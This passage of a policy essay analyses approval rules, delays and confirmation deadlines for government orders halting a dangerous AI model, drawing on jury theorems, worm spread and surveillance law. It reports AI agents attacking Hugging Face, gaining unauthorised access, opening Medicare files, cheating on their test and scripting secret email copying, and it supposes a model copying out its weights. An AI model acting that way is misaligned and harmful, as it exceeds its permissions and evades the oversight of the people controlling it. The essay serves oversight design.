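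If all three officials must agree to a halt (a 3-of-3 rule), the arrangement is a hierarchy. If any one of them can order it (1-of-3), it is a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the rules in between, where k of n members must agree. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that the two extreme forms are usually not the best available.

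The argument for majority voting, one of the rules in between, dates to 1785. The French mathematician Condorcet studied groups whose members are each more likely than not to be right and whose mistakes are independent, meaning that one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. He showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as such a group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most come up right.

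### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well officials judge AI halts. Suppose that a single approver would miss 10 percent of warranted halts and allow 30 percent of unwarranted ones, and that approvers judge independently.

If each of three approvers independently has a 0.9 chance of backing a warranted halt and a 0.3 chance of backing an unwarranted one, the chance that all three agree is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, for a warranted halt and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, for an unwarranted one. Requiring all three to agree therefore blocks about 97% of unwarranted halts, but also about 27% of warranted ones.

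Under a 2-of-3 rule, a halt goes ahead if all three officials approve or if exactly two do. Any of the three could be the one who refuses, so the chance that a warranted halt is approved is 0.729 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.972. For an unwarranted halt, it is 0.027 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.216. Both figures are better than the 0.9 and 0.3 for a single approver, because one official's mistake is no longer enough to block a warranted halt or cause an unwarranted one.

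| Rule | Chance of approval if the halt is warranted | Chance of approval if it is unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| The Secretary and either of two others | 89.1% | 15.3% |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The 2-of-3 rule misses so few halts only because two officials can issue an order over the third's objection, even the Commerce Secretary's. The FRONTIER Act would not allow that, since it lets only the Secretary order a halt. If Congress kept that restriction and also required the Secretary to get the agreement of either of two colleagues, wrongful halts would fall by about half, but missed halts would rise from 10 percent to 10.9 percent.

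### When approvers make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Grofman, Owen and Feld described one way it can fail, in which each voter has some probability of following an "opinion leader". Suppose that all three approvers vote as one leader does with probability 0.8, perhaps because they share a boss or a briefing, and otherwise judge independently. The 3-of-3 rule then approves an unwarranted halt with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.027, or 24.5 percent. With full independence the figure was 2.7 percent, and with a single approver it was 30 percent. The 2-of-3 rule also loses most of its advantage, approving 91.4 percent of warranted halts and 28.3 percent of unwarranted ones.

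Approvers who judge independently can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine that the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so a larger jury is no less likely to be misled. They prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which may be well below 100%.

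In the Halden case, the equivalent of the hair would be a backup error that looks exactly like a model copying itself out. Suppose one unwarranted request in five rests on such misleading logs, and each approver backs those halts with probability 0.9 and other unwarranted halts with probability 0.15. Each approver still backs 30 percent of unwarranted halts overall. But three approvers who must all agree would now approve 14.9 percent of them, more than five times as many as in the original example, even though they never spoke to each other. A very large committee using majority rule would still approve about 20 percent, because nearly all its members would misread the same logs.

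As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, secret voting would not solve this, because voters who can't influence each other still have the same evidence. Congress would gain more by choosing an approver with a separate source of information. The Director of National Intelligence, for example, might know that Halden itself rents the outside server, which would expose the backup error at once.

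### How much worse must a missed halt be?

Whether 3-of-3 is better than one approver depends on how many requests are warranted and on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that one request in ten is warranted, so that 1,000 requests include 100 warranted halts and 900 unwarranted ones. With the original, independent approvers, the expected results are:

| Rule | Missed halts per 1,000 requests | Wrongful halts per 1,000 requests |
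|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10.0 | 270.0 |
| Any two of three | 2.8 | 194.4 |
| All three | 27.1 | 24.3 |

Moving from one approver to three who must all agree adds 17.1 missed halts and prevents 245.7 wrongful ones. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a missed halt does less than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongful one (245.7 / 17.1 ≈ 14.4).

The comparison with 2-of-3 is less favourable to unanimity. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 adds 24.3 missed halts and prevents 170.1 wrongful ones, so it pays only if a missed halt costs less than 7 times as much. By the same method, letting any one of the three act alone would be best only if a missed halt cost more than 147 times as much as a wrongful one. With three officials available, 2-of-3 is therefore the best of these rules for every ratio between 7 and 147. The limits of 7 and 147 also follow from the general condition that Sah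 and Stiglitz derived for the best k. (Above a ratio of about 3,100, the same arithmetic recommends granting every request without reading it, which is a reason to be careful with very large estimates of harm.)

Nobody knows the real ratio. If a wrongful 30-day halt cost Halden and its customers $200 million, 14.4 times that would be about $2.9 billion. This is more than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which begins at $1 billion in property damage, but a major cyberattack or an epidemic could cost far more. The cost of a missed halt also depends on how likely the harm was. If letting the model run creates a one-in-ten chance of $20 billion in damage, missing the halt costs $2 billion on average.

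The result also depends on the share of requests that are warranted. If only one request in 100 is warranted, the break-even ratio between one approver and 3-of-3 rises to 158. If half are warranted, it falls to 1.6. The rule can change this share, because a Secretary who expects three officials to read the file may send only strong cases. Unanimity would then mostly block warranted requests.

If the approvers follow one leader with probability 0.8, the break-even ratio stays at 14.4, because a 3-of-3 rule then prevents a fifth as many wrongful halts and adds a fifth as many missed ones. But if the law requires three signatures, Halden's model keeps running until the slowest official has signed, even when two of the three only copy the leader.

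### How long do the approvals take?

Suppose each approver takes 4 hours to answer on average, and response times are independent and exponentially distributed. Most answers then come fairly quickly, a few take very long, and an approver who hasn't answered yet will take another 4 hours on average, however long the wait has already been.

If three approvers start at the same time, the first answer arrives after an average of 4/3 hours, since any of the three can provide it. The second takes another 4/2 hours on average, and the third another 4. The average wait is therefore 3.3 hours for two answers and 7.3 hours for all three. If each approver waits for the one before to answer, the average wait for all three is 4 + 4 + 4, or 12 hours.

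The table gives the average wait if the approvers agree, and the chance that this wait exceeds 12 hours. The last column shows how often a warranted halt gets every required approval within 12 hours. It also allows for refusals, using the earlier probability of 0.9.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 12 hours | Warranted halt approved within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 4.0 hours | 5.0% | 85.5% |
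| Any two of three | 3.3 hours | 0.7% | 94.3% |
| The Secretary and either of two others | 4.7 hours | 5.2% | 83.7% |
| All three in parallel | 7.3 hours | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| All three in sequence | 12.0 hours | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The 3.3-hour figure for 2-of-3 applies only when the first two officials to answer both approve. If one refuses, the order has to wait for the third. With those cases included, warranted halts that get approved take an average of 4 hours, the same as with a single approver.

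If an order that takes more than 12 hours comes too late to help, it counts as a missed halt. Requiring all three officials to approve in parallel, instead of just one, is then worthwhile only if a missed halt does less than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful one. If the three approve in sequence, the limit is about 6 times. In reality, the harm may grow gradually during the wait or happen all at once.

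Sah and Stiglitz also found that simultaneous review causes the least delay and a hierarchy the most. They pointed out that a hierarchy saves work. In the example, an average of about 1.5 approvers would read each request under sequential review, against 3 if they all start together. That saving may be worthwhile for investment projects, but it is a poor reason to lengthen the average wait from 7.3 hours to 12 for an emergency order that officials might request once a year.

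Response times are unlikely to be independent either. At 3 a.m. in Washington all three approvers may be asleep, and a 2-of-3 rule would then save less time than the table suggests. By contrast, the officials who rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were all working on the problem that weekend, so they could answer at almost the same time.

### Approvers who discount their own doubts

The example also assumes that approvers judge the evidence the same way under any voting rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, questioned this assumption for juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt might reason that if all the others are voting to convict, they have probably seen something convincing, and so vote to convict as well. When many jurors reason this way,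 unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows.

Suppose the Director of National Intelligence thinks the Halden logs show a backup error. If one request in ten is warranted, the chance that this one is warranted is 1 in 64, based on the Director's reading alone. But the Director's refusal matters only if the other two approvers say yes. If both do so based on their own evidence, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Approving is then the better choice, despite the Director's doubts, if a missed halt does more than 7 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

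The other two approvers can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. If a missed halt is 30 times as bad as a wrongful one, an approver with doubts still approves about half the time in the model's equilibrium. The 3-of-3 rule then allows 28.3 percent of unwarranted halts and misses 14 percent of warranted ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule with the same weighting, approvers do best by voting on their own evidence, so the earlier rates of 21.6 percent for wrongful halts and 2.8 percent for missed ones still hold, and both are lower than under the 3-of-3 rule.

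Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic approvers ten years earlier. They found that committee members do best by following their own evidence, provided each is more likely than not to back a good project and to reject a bad one. But they compared this only with voting against the evidence. They did not consider members who ignore their evidence, as jurors do in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

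Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. People apparently discounted their doubts, but not consistently enough to cancel the protection a veto gives against wrongful conviction.

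Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the theory left out two features of real trials. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a jury that fails to agree produces a mistrial, after which prosecutors can try again. If the theory includes either feature, jurors may have good reason to vote honestly. Both features have counterparts in a halt decision, since approvers can telephone each other and the Secretary can renew a request that one of them has refused. But a mistrial does not by itself release a dangerous defendant, while Halden's model would keep running between requests. Feddersen also told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

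Sheila Bair seems to have discounted her own doubts about Wachovia in 2008, partly because other officials also had a say. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that each approver should have to write down an independent view of the evidence before learning how the others intend to vote. The approvers could then share what they know and change their minds, and their original views would remain on file.

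### Carelessness and blame

An approver may also study the file less closely because two other people will read it. Approvers would have to become much less careful before this cancelled the benefit of the extra approvals. If carelessness raised each approver's chance of backing an unwarranted halt from 0.3 to 0.5, the 3-of-3 rule would still let through only 12.5 percent of such halts, as long as their mistakes were independent. The chance would have to reach 0.67 before three careless approvers let through as many unwarranted halts as one careful approver. If all three relied on the same staff summary, their mistakes would be less independent, and much less carelessness would cancel the benefit.

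Fear of blame, by contrast, makes approvers more likely to refuse. Suppose it lowers each approver's chance of backing a warranted halt from 0.9 to 0.7, and an unwarranted one from 0.3 to 0.1. A single approver would then miss 30 percent of warranted halts, and the 3-of-3 rule would miss 66 percent. A 2-of-3 rule would miss 22 percent and allow only 3 percent of unwarranted ones, so it would still do better than a single approver on both counts.

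That advantage disappears if approvers become so fearful that they are more likely to refuse a warranted halt than to approve it. Condorcet's result then reverses. If each official would back a warranted halt only 40 percent of the time, three officials under a 2-of-3 rule would approve about 35 percent of warranted halts, compared with 40 percent for one official acting alone.

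## How much delay can an AI emergency bear?

In the worked example, requiring three officials instead of one to approve a halt lengthened the average wait by about 3.3 hours. The effect of this delay depends on how fast the danger grows. If the danger doubles every D hours, a delay of d hours multiplies it by 2^(d/D), so a delay of twice the doubling time quadruples it.

The table applies the formula to delays of 3.3 hours and two days. Two days is the most that the three approvals could have delayed the government's protection of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. "Limit reached" means that the danger can grow no further, for example because a computer worm has infected every machine it can.

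| Doubling time | After 3.3 more hours | After two more days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.08% larger | 1.1% larger |
| 1 week | 1.4% larger | 22% larger |
| 1 day | 10% larger | 4 times as large |
| 1 hour | 10 times as large | Limit reached |
| 37 minutes (Code Red worm, 2001) | 41 times as large | Limit reached |
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer worm, 2003) | Limit reached | Limit reached |

One rough measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

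The fastest rates in the table come from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*. Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003, and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). At its initial rate, it would have spread from one computer to 75,000, roughly the number it infected, in under two and a half minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, concluded that the worm had spread too quickly for any human response to be effective.

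One official acting alone would have been too late for Slammer, so two more approvals would have made no difference. At the slow end of the table, the extra approvals do almost no harm. The number of approvers matters most between these extremes. If officials will accept 10 percent growth while they wait, the extra delay can be about one-seventh of the doubling time, so an extra 3.3 hours is tolerable when the danger doubles no faster than once a day. If the danger doubles every 24 minutes, it grows a thousandfold in the 4 hours that a single approver takes on average, and even the quickest approval rule is of little use.

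### When the danger does not double

In some emergencies, the harm occurs all at once. Suppose Halden's model really is copying its weights to an outside server, the weights take up one terabyte, and the connection carries one gigabit per second. The transfer takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The server holds an incomplete model until the transfer finishes, after which a halt order to Halden cannot get the weights back. Requiring three approvers would add 3.3 hours, which is longer than the whole transfer.

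Officials will rarely know when such a transfer will end. If they think it is equally likely to finish at any moment in the next two days, an extra 3.3 hours of delay has about a 7 percent chance of letting it finish before they can stop it.

The four-month doubling time is also easy to misapply, because it describes progress across the industry from one model to the next. Halden's finished model does not become more capable while officials read the file, but it may gain copies of itself or access to more computers, and the number of copies or computers can double much faster.

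Earlier delays make later ones more harmful. If a danger doubles every day and nobody notices it for six days, it is 64 times its original size when the case reaches the approvers. If they take another 3.3 hours to agree, it grows by 10 percent, which is more than six times its original size.

### How long the incidents of 2026 took to stop

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. The company found a more serious problem on July 5, took one system offline, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

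Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had come across and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack.

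A Commerce Secretary with sole power to order a halt could hardly have used it well between July 16 and July 20. The government could have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not which developer to stop, and ordering every developer to halt would have shut down many harmless models.

The approvals would have mattered more on July 19. An alert went off at OpenAI at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 5:37 p.m. In that time, agents gained access to more of OpenAI's own systems. They first did so at 2:43 p.m., according to the company's timeline, so a stop within two and a half hours of the alert might have prevented the further access. Waiting another 3.3 hours for approvals would have left the agents running until almost 9 p.m.

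Carrying out the decision took longer still. OpenAI traced the attack on July 20 but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. Getting three officials to approve a halt on July 20 would not have been the slowest part of that process.

Another case took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The company reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. If those dates are right, the government did not know for 84 days and so could not have acted. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian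 officials would probably never have found out if the company had not admitted it.

Reporting can be slow even when an incident does no harm. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that a few weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
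| Monitoring alert on June 27 to the start of the Hugging Face attack | 14 days |
| End of the attack to the alert of July 19 | 6 days |
| Alert of July 19 to the first steps to stop the tests | 5.6 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own role | 4 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to the end of all training and use of the main model | 5 days |
| Opening of the Medicare files to notice to the Australian government, by the reported dates | 84 days |
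| Extra wait for three approvers in the worked example | 3.3 hours |

In these cases, faster detection and reporting would have saved far more time than removing two approvers. The same may be true under the FRONTIER Act, which gives an outside evaluator up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. A danger that doubles every day grows by 10 percent in 3.3 hours and eightfold in 72 hours.

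But Congress should be careful about applying the lesson to later emergencies. OpenAI is adding more monitoring, and if an alert reaches officials within minutes, the approvals could become the longest delay. The agents also worked quickly once they started. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the independent investigation of the attack, reports that the agents developed a general method of cheating on their test within 4 hours. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected the duration, and Hindustan Times puts it at about two and a half days. Depending on which duration is right, the agents took roughly 500 to 1,000 actions in an average 3.3-hour period, though many of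 these may have achieved nothing.

#### Deciding before the cause is known

The independent investigation took much longer than any approval would. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident, including finding which training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

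An approver who insists on knowing why Halden's model acted as it did will therefore usually answer too late. The approvers would have to decide a simpler question, such as whether the model is still sending data to the outside server. A halt law could state that they need only decide that simpler question, because a cautious official might otherwise refuse when the cause is unexplained.

### How fast might AI research speed up?

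Companies already use AI models to help develop new ones, and researchers disagree about how much this will accelerate progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that if AI systems took over this research entirely, they would probably make more than three years of progress in less than one, and that ten years of progress in one is less likely. Three years of progress in one would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 40 days, and a 3.3-hour delay would then allow growth of about 0.2 percent.

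*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster scenario, in which AI systems come to make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Roughly translated, that would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.3 days. The extra 3.3 hours would then allow 4 percent growth, and two days of approvals would allow 81 percent. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers a jump from human-level to far superhuman AI within minutes, hours or days, and in the shortest of these cases officials would not have time to read the file.

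Other researchers doubt that change will be so abrupt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will unfold over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and much of what developers need to learn comes only from real-world use. Developers also need computing power and time to run experiments, even if an AI system can propose them quickly. If progress slows for these reasons, the four-month figure overstates how fast the general danger is growing.

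The disagreement matters more when deciding whether to halt a training run than when stopping a model that is already loose on a network. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long and had no intelligence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to improve themselves either. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress should still want a way to stop an AI agent within minutes.

Many insiders told Axios they expected a major incident within six to twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Dario Amodei has also warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in the coming months. The insiders may know things that outsiders do not, but neither forecast gives a doubling time. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company did not treat the disasters in its own exercises as inevitable.

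An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. If it is the last, officials would be unwise to assume the next emergency will also give them a week to find out who is responsible.

### Have officials practised the decision?

No published exercise appears to have measured how long officials take to approve an AI halt. Several have examined what officials would want to know and do, and the results help explain what would take up the time.

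RAND, a research organisation, ran four two-hour exercises in 2025. Each had 11 to 14 participants, who played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the President in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. The participants first heard about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that the government could not trace. The scenario then moved ahead a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

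In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that the choices of participants in the scenario depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. An attack by China might call for preparing for war, while stopping a rogue AI might call for rapid cooperation with China, and participants did not think the government could do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Participants also wanted to shut down only selected systems, but they doubted that the government could. They said it would need a detailed plan, and agreements with the companies that built and operated the systems, before a crisis began.

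These exercises provide little evidence about approval delay. The participants only advised the President, and the scenario moved forward a week whether or not they had agreed. Nobody had to sign an order while a model was running or track down an official who was asleep or on a plane.

Another RAND series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, comes closer to a finding about time. In seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, China used public anger about AI to stir up unrest in the United States and then attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond soon enough to be useful. The published summary gives no decision times and attributes the difficulty to the mixture of protest, foreign influence and physical attacks. Removing required approvers would not have made the attacker easier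 to identify.

Other exercises have involved more officials or a scenario closer to the Halden case. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. Participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence, as the approvers would with Halden's logs. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The organisers concluded in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) that existing methods of crisis response might not suit the speed of AI threats, but they published no measurements of that speed.

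The US government has also practised with companies. CISA, its cybersecurity agency, held its first AI exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information, which would shorten the time before a halt request reached the approvers, but they did not have to decide on a halt order.

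People can check evidence quickly when they have prepared for it, as a false alarm in 1979 showed. On November 9 that year, a recording of a simulated missile attack entered the US warning system by mistake, and air-defence aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Officers knew what a missile attack should look like and had ways to test a warning, but no government has comparable experience with a model that may be copying itself.

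A better exercise would be easy to design. Organisers could send officials logs at an unannounced hour, with a real escape in some files and a harmless backup in others. They could assign some requests to one approver and others to three, then record each answer and when it arrived. The exercise would measure approval delay, wrongful halts and missed halts together, and its results could replace the invented numbers in the worked example.

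### Which emergencies leave room for several approvals

If Halden's evaluator concludes that a model due for release in three weeks would help people build biological weapons, several officials and even a judge have time to study the evidence before the release. They also have time if a training run may produce a dangerous model next month, as long as the unfinished model has no access to outside systems. In these cases the approvers can take days, and the law should give them a deadline tied to the expected release or the end of training.

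It is harder to judge how much delay is safe when employees already use an unreleased model. The officials in the Halden case might have days or only a couple of hours, and they may not be able to tell which from the disputed logs. If one official can first order Halden to block outgoing transfers, and the block works, the approvers can spend the weekend deciding whether Halden must also stop training. If Halden refuses or cannot block the transfers reliably, waiting for three approvals becomes much riskier.

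Once agents are spreading through other people's computers, waiting for signatures makes little sense. The developer needs an automatic stop, arranged in advance, with a trigger that software can detect. For example, Halden's systems could cut off a model within seconds if it tried to send a large amount of data to a server that was not on an approved list. The law could still require several officials to approve the trigger months earlier, when a day's delay would do little harm.

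Such a trigger would sometimes go off by mistake too. A backup error might set it off as easily as a real escape, so the automatic response should do little harm in a false alarm. The system also has to cover every running copy of the model, which OpenAI found difficult in July even after it had decided to stop.

Officials may be able to estimate the doubling time as an emergency develops. If agents have entered 50 computers by noon and 200 by 4 p.m., the number is doubling every two hours, and an extra 3.3 hours of delay would roughly triple it. But early on, officials may have only one reliable count, or none. Congress could therefore base the number of approvals required on something easier to check, such as whether the model can reach computers outside the developer's network. If it can, officials should assume the danger may grow faster than they can confer.

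## Can a halt take effect first and be approved afterwards?

When a dangerous model can access external computers, a halt may have to start before a second official has reviewed the case. One official could stop the model immediately, and the order would expire unless others approved it by a deadline.

In the Halden case, the model would stop on Friday night, and the Director of National Intelligence would study the logs while it was off. A slow answer from the Director would no longer cause a missed halt. But a mistaken or malicious order would harm Halden until somebody reviewed it, and the extent of the harm would depend largely on how long the first order lasts and what happens if the reviewer does not reply.

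### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs when police and intelligence agencies may intercept messages or hack devices. Normally two people must agree before they start. A minister (or, for police hacking, usually a chief officer) decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it.

In an urgent case, the warrant can take effect before a judge approves it. Part 2 of the Act, *Lawful interception of communications*, then requires the minister to inform a Judicial Commissioner, who must decide whether to approve the warrant by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the minister cannot renew it. The minister also loses the usual right to ask the head of the Commissioners to reconsider.

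With a deadline of three working days, a warrant issued on a Friday night can run until the end of Wednesday, which is more than five days. During the Covid pandemic, the government temporarily extended the deadline to the ninth working day, so a Friday warrant could have run for almost two weeks. A halt law should set its deadline in hours because Halden also loses money at weekends.

The latest figures come from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the system. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives these numbers for the two main powers aimed at particular targets:

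| Power | Considered by a judge | Refused | Approved | Urgent, as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 3,059 | 1 | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) |
| Hacking of devices | 3,036 | 8 | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) |

Judges refused about one in 700 applications for these two powers, and 13 applications in total across all the powers they review. Refusals were similarly rare in earlier years. Judges therefore formally block very little of what ministers and police chiefs want to do. The figures are much weaker evidence on whether judges catch bad applications, partly because judges apply the principles of judicial review, which means they check whether the decision to issue the warrant was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the matter afresh.

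Judges can also get an application changed without refusing it. In 2024 they asked for clarification in 93 cases, seven times the number of refusals. They approved most of the 93 after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request.

A refusal rate can leave out much of the scrutiny that approvers apply. In 2024, IPCO's staff rejected only 65 of 320,539 requests for communications data (records such as who called whom and when), or about one in 5,000. But they sent back 29,129, or 9 percent, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. An AI law that requires reports on how approvers behave should therefore count requests that officials revised or withdrew, as well as refusals.

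Figures on urgent warrants suggest that officials would not reserve a fast route for rare emergencies. In 2016, before judges had any role, the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported that about 2.5 percent of interception warrants were urgent. By 2024 the share was more than three times as high. The comparison is loose because "urgent" used to mean that a senior official signed the warrant on the minister's behalf, and now means that the warrant takes effect before a judge has approved it.

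### Emergency surveillance in the United States

US law has a similar rule for spying on foreign powers and their agents. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must normally approve the surveillance first. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start it alone but must tell a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. Unless a judge approves it, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

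After a refusal, the government also cannot use the information it gathered in a trial or other official proceeding, and it cannot use what it learned about Americans without their consent unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. An Attorney General with a weak case therefore has less reason to act first and seek approval later.

A halt order has no such gain to take away. If the Director refuses to confirm the Halden order on Monday, Halden cannot recover the lost weekend. Congress could create a substitute by making the government pay a company's costs whenever an order ends unconfirmed. This would compensate the company and might make the Secretary more careful. It could also make the Secretary hesitate over a warranted halt, especially if the money came from the department's budget.

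Unlike the target of secret surveillance, Halden would know within minutes that its model had been stopped, and its engineers could explain the logs to the Director over the weekend.

### When silence blocks an order and when it doesn't

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) two emergency powers with opposite defaults if the President does nothing. The first lets it suspend all trading in the stock market for up to 90 days. Under the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the suspension has no effect until the President notifies the SEC that he "does not disapprove". Silence is not enough despite that wording, so the markets stay open if the White House does not reply.

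The second power covers narrower emergency orders, such as changing a trading rule. These start at once and last up to 10 business days, and the SEC can extend them to at most 30 calendar days. The President can end one at any time but does not have to approve it, so this kind of order does continue if the President does nothing.

In September 2008 the SEC used the second power to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, in the shares of about 800 financial companies. The ban lasted roughly three weeks. At the end of that year the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the Commission would not do it again, knowing what it had since learned. President Bush could have stopped the ban but did not, which might mean that he agreed with it or that he was busy with other problems during the worst weeks of the financial crisis.

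| Power | Who can start it | If nobody else answers |
|---|---|---|
| UK urgent warrant | A minister or police chief | It lapses after the fifth working day |
| US emergency surveillance | The Attorney General | It ends after 7 days |
| SEC market-wide suspension | Nobody alone | It never starts |
| SEC emergency order | The SEC | It runs for its full term, at most 30 days |

The rule in the second row is probably the best one to copy for an AI halt. A rule like the third would leave Halden's model running if the President was asleep, and a rule like the fourth would count a busy Director's failure to respond as approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody outside the Commerce Department has to approve a provisional order, because the Secretary who issues it also decides whether to continue it.

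The official who must confirm could still be unavailable for days. An earlier version of section 12(k) required the President's approval for a market-wide suspension, and the Justice Department concluded that he could delegate that decision to the Treasury Secretary. If the halt law named deputies who could confirm in the official's place, no such legal opinion would be needed.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

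A confirmation rule can fail over time if the people who must confirm get used to saying yes. Israel's parliament can renew the country's state of emergency every year, and the government's emergency regulations last three months unless parliament extends them. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that renewal has become routine despite these votes and some Supreme Court limits.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the President declare an emergency and act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

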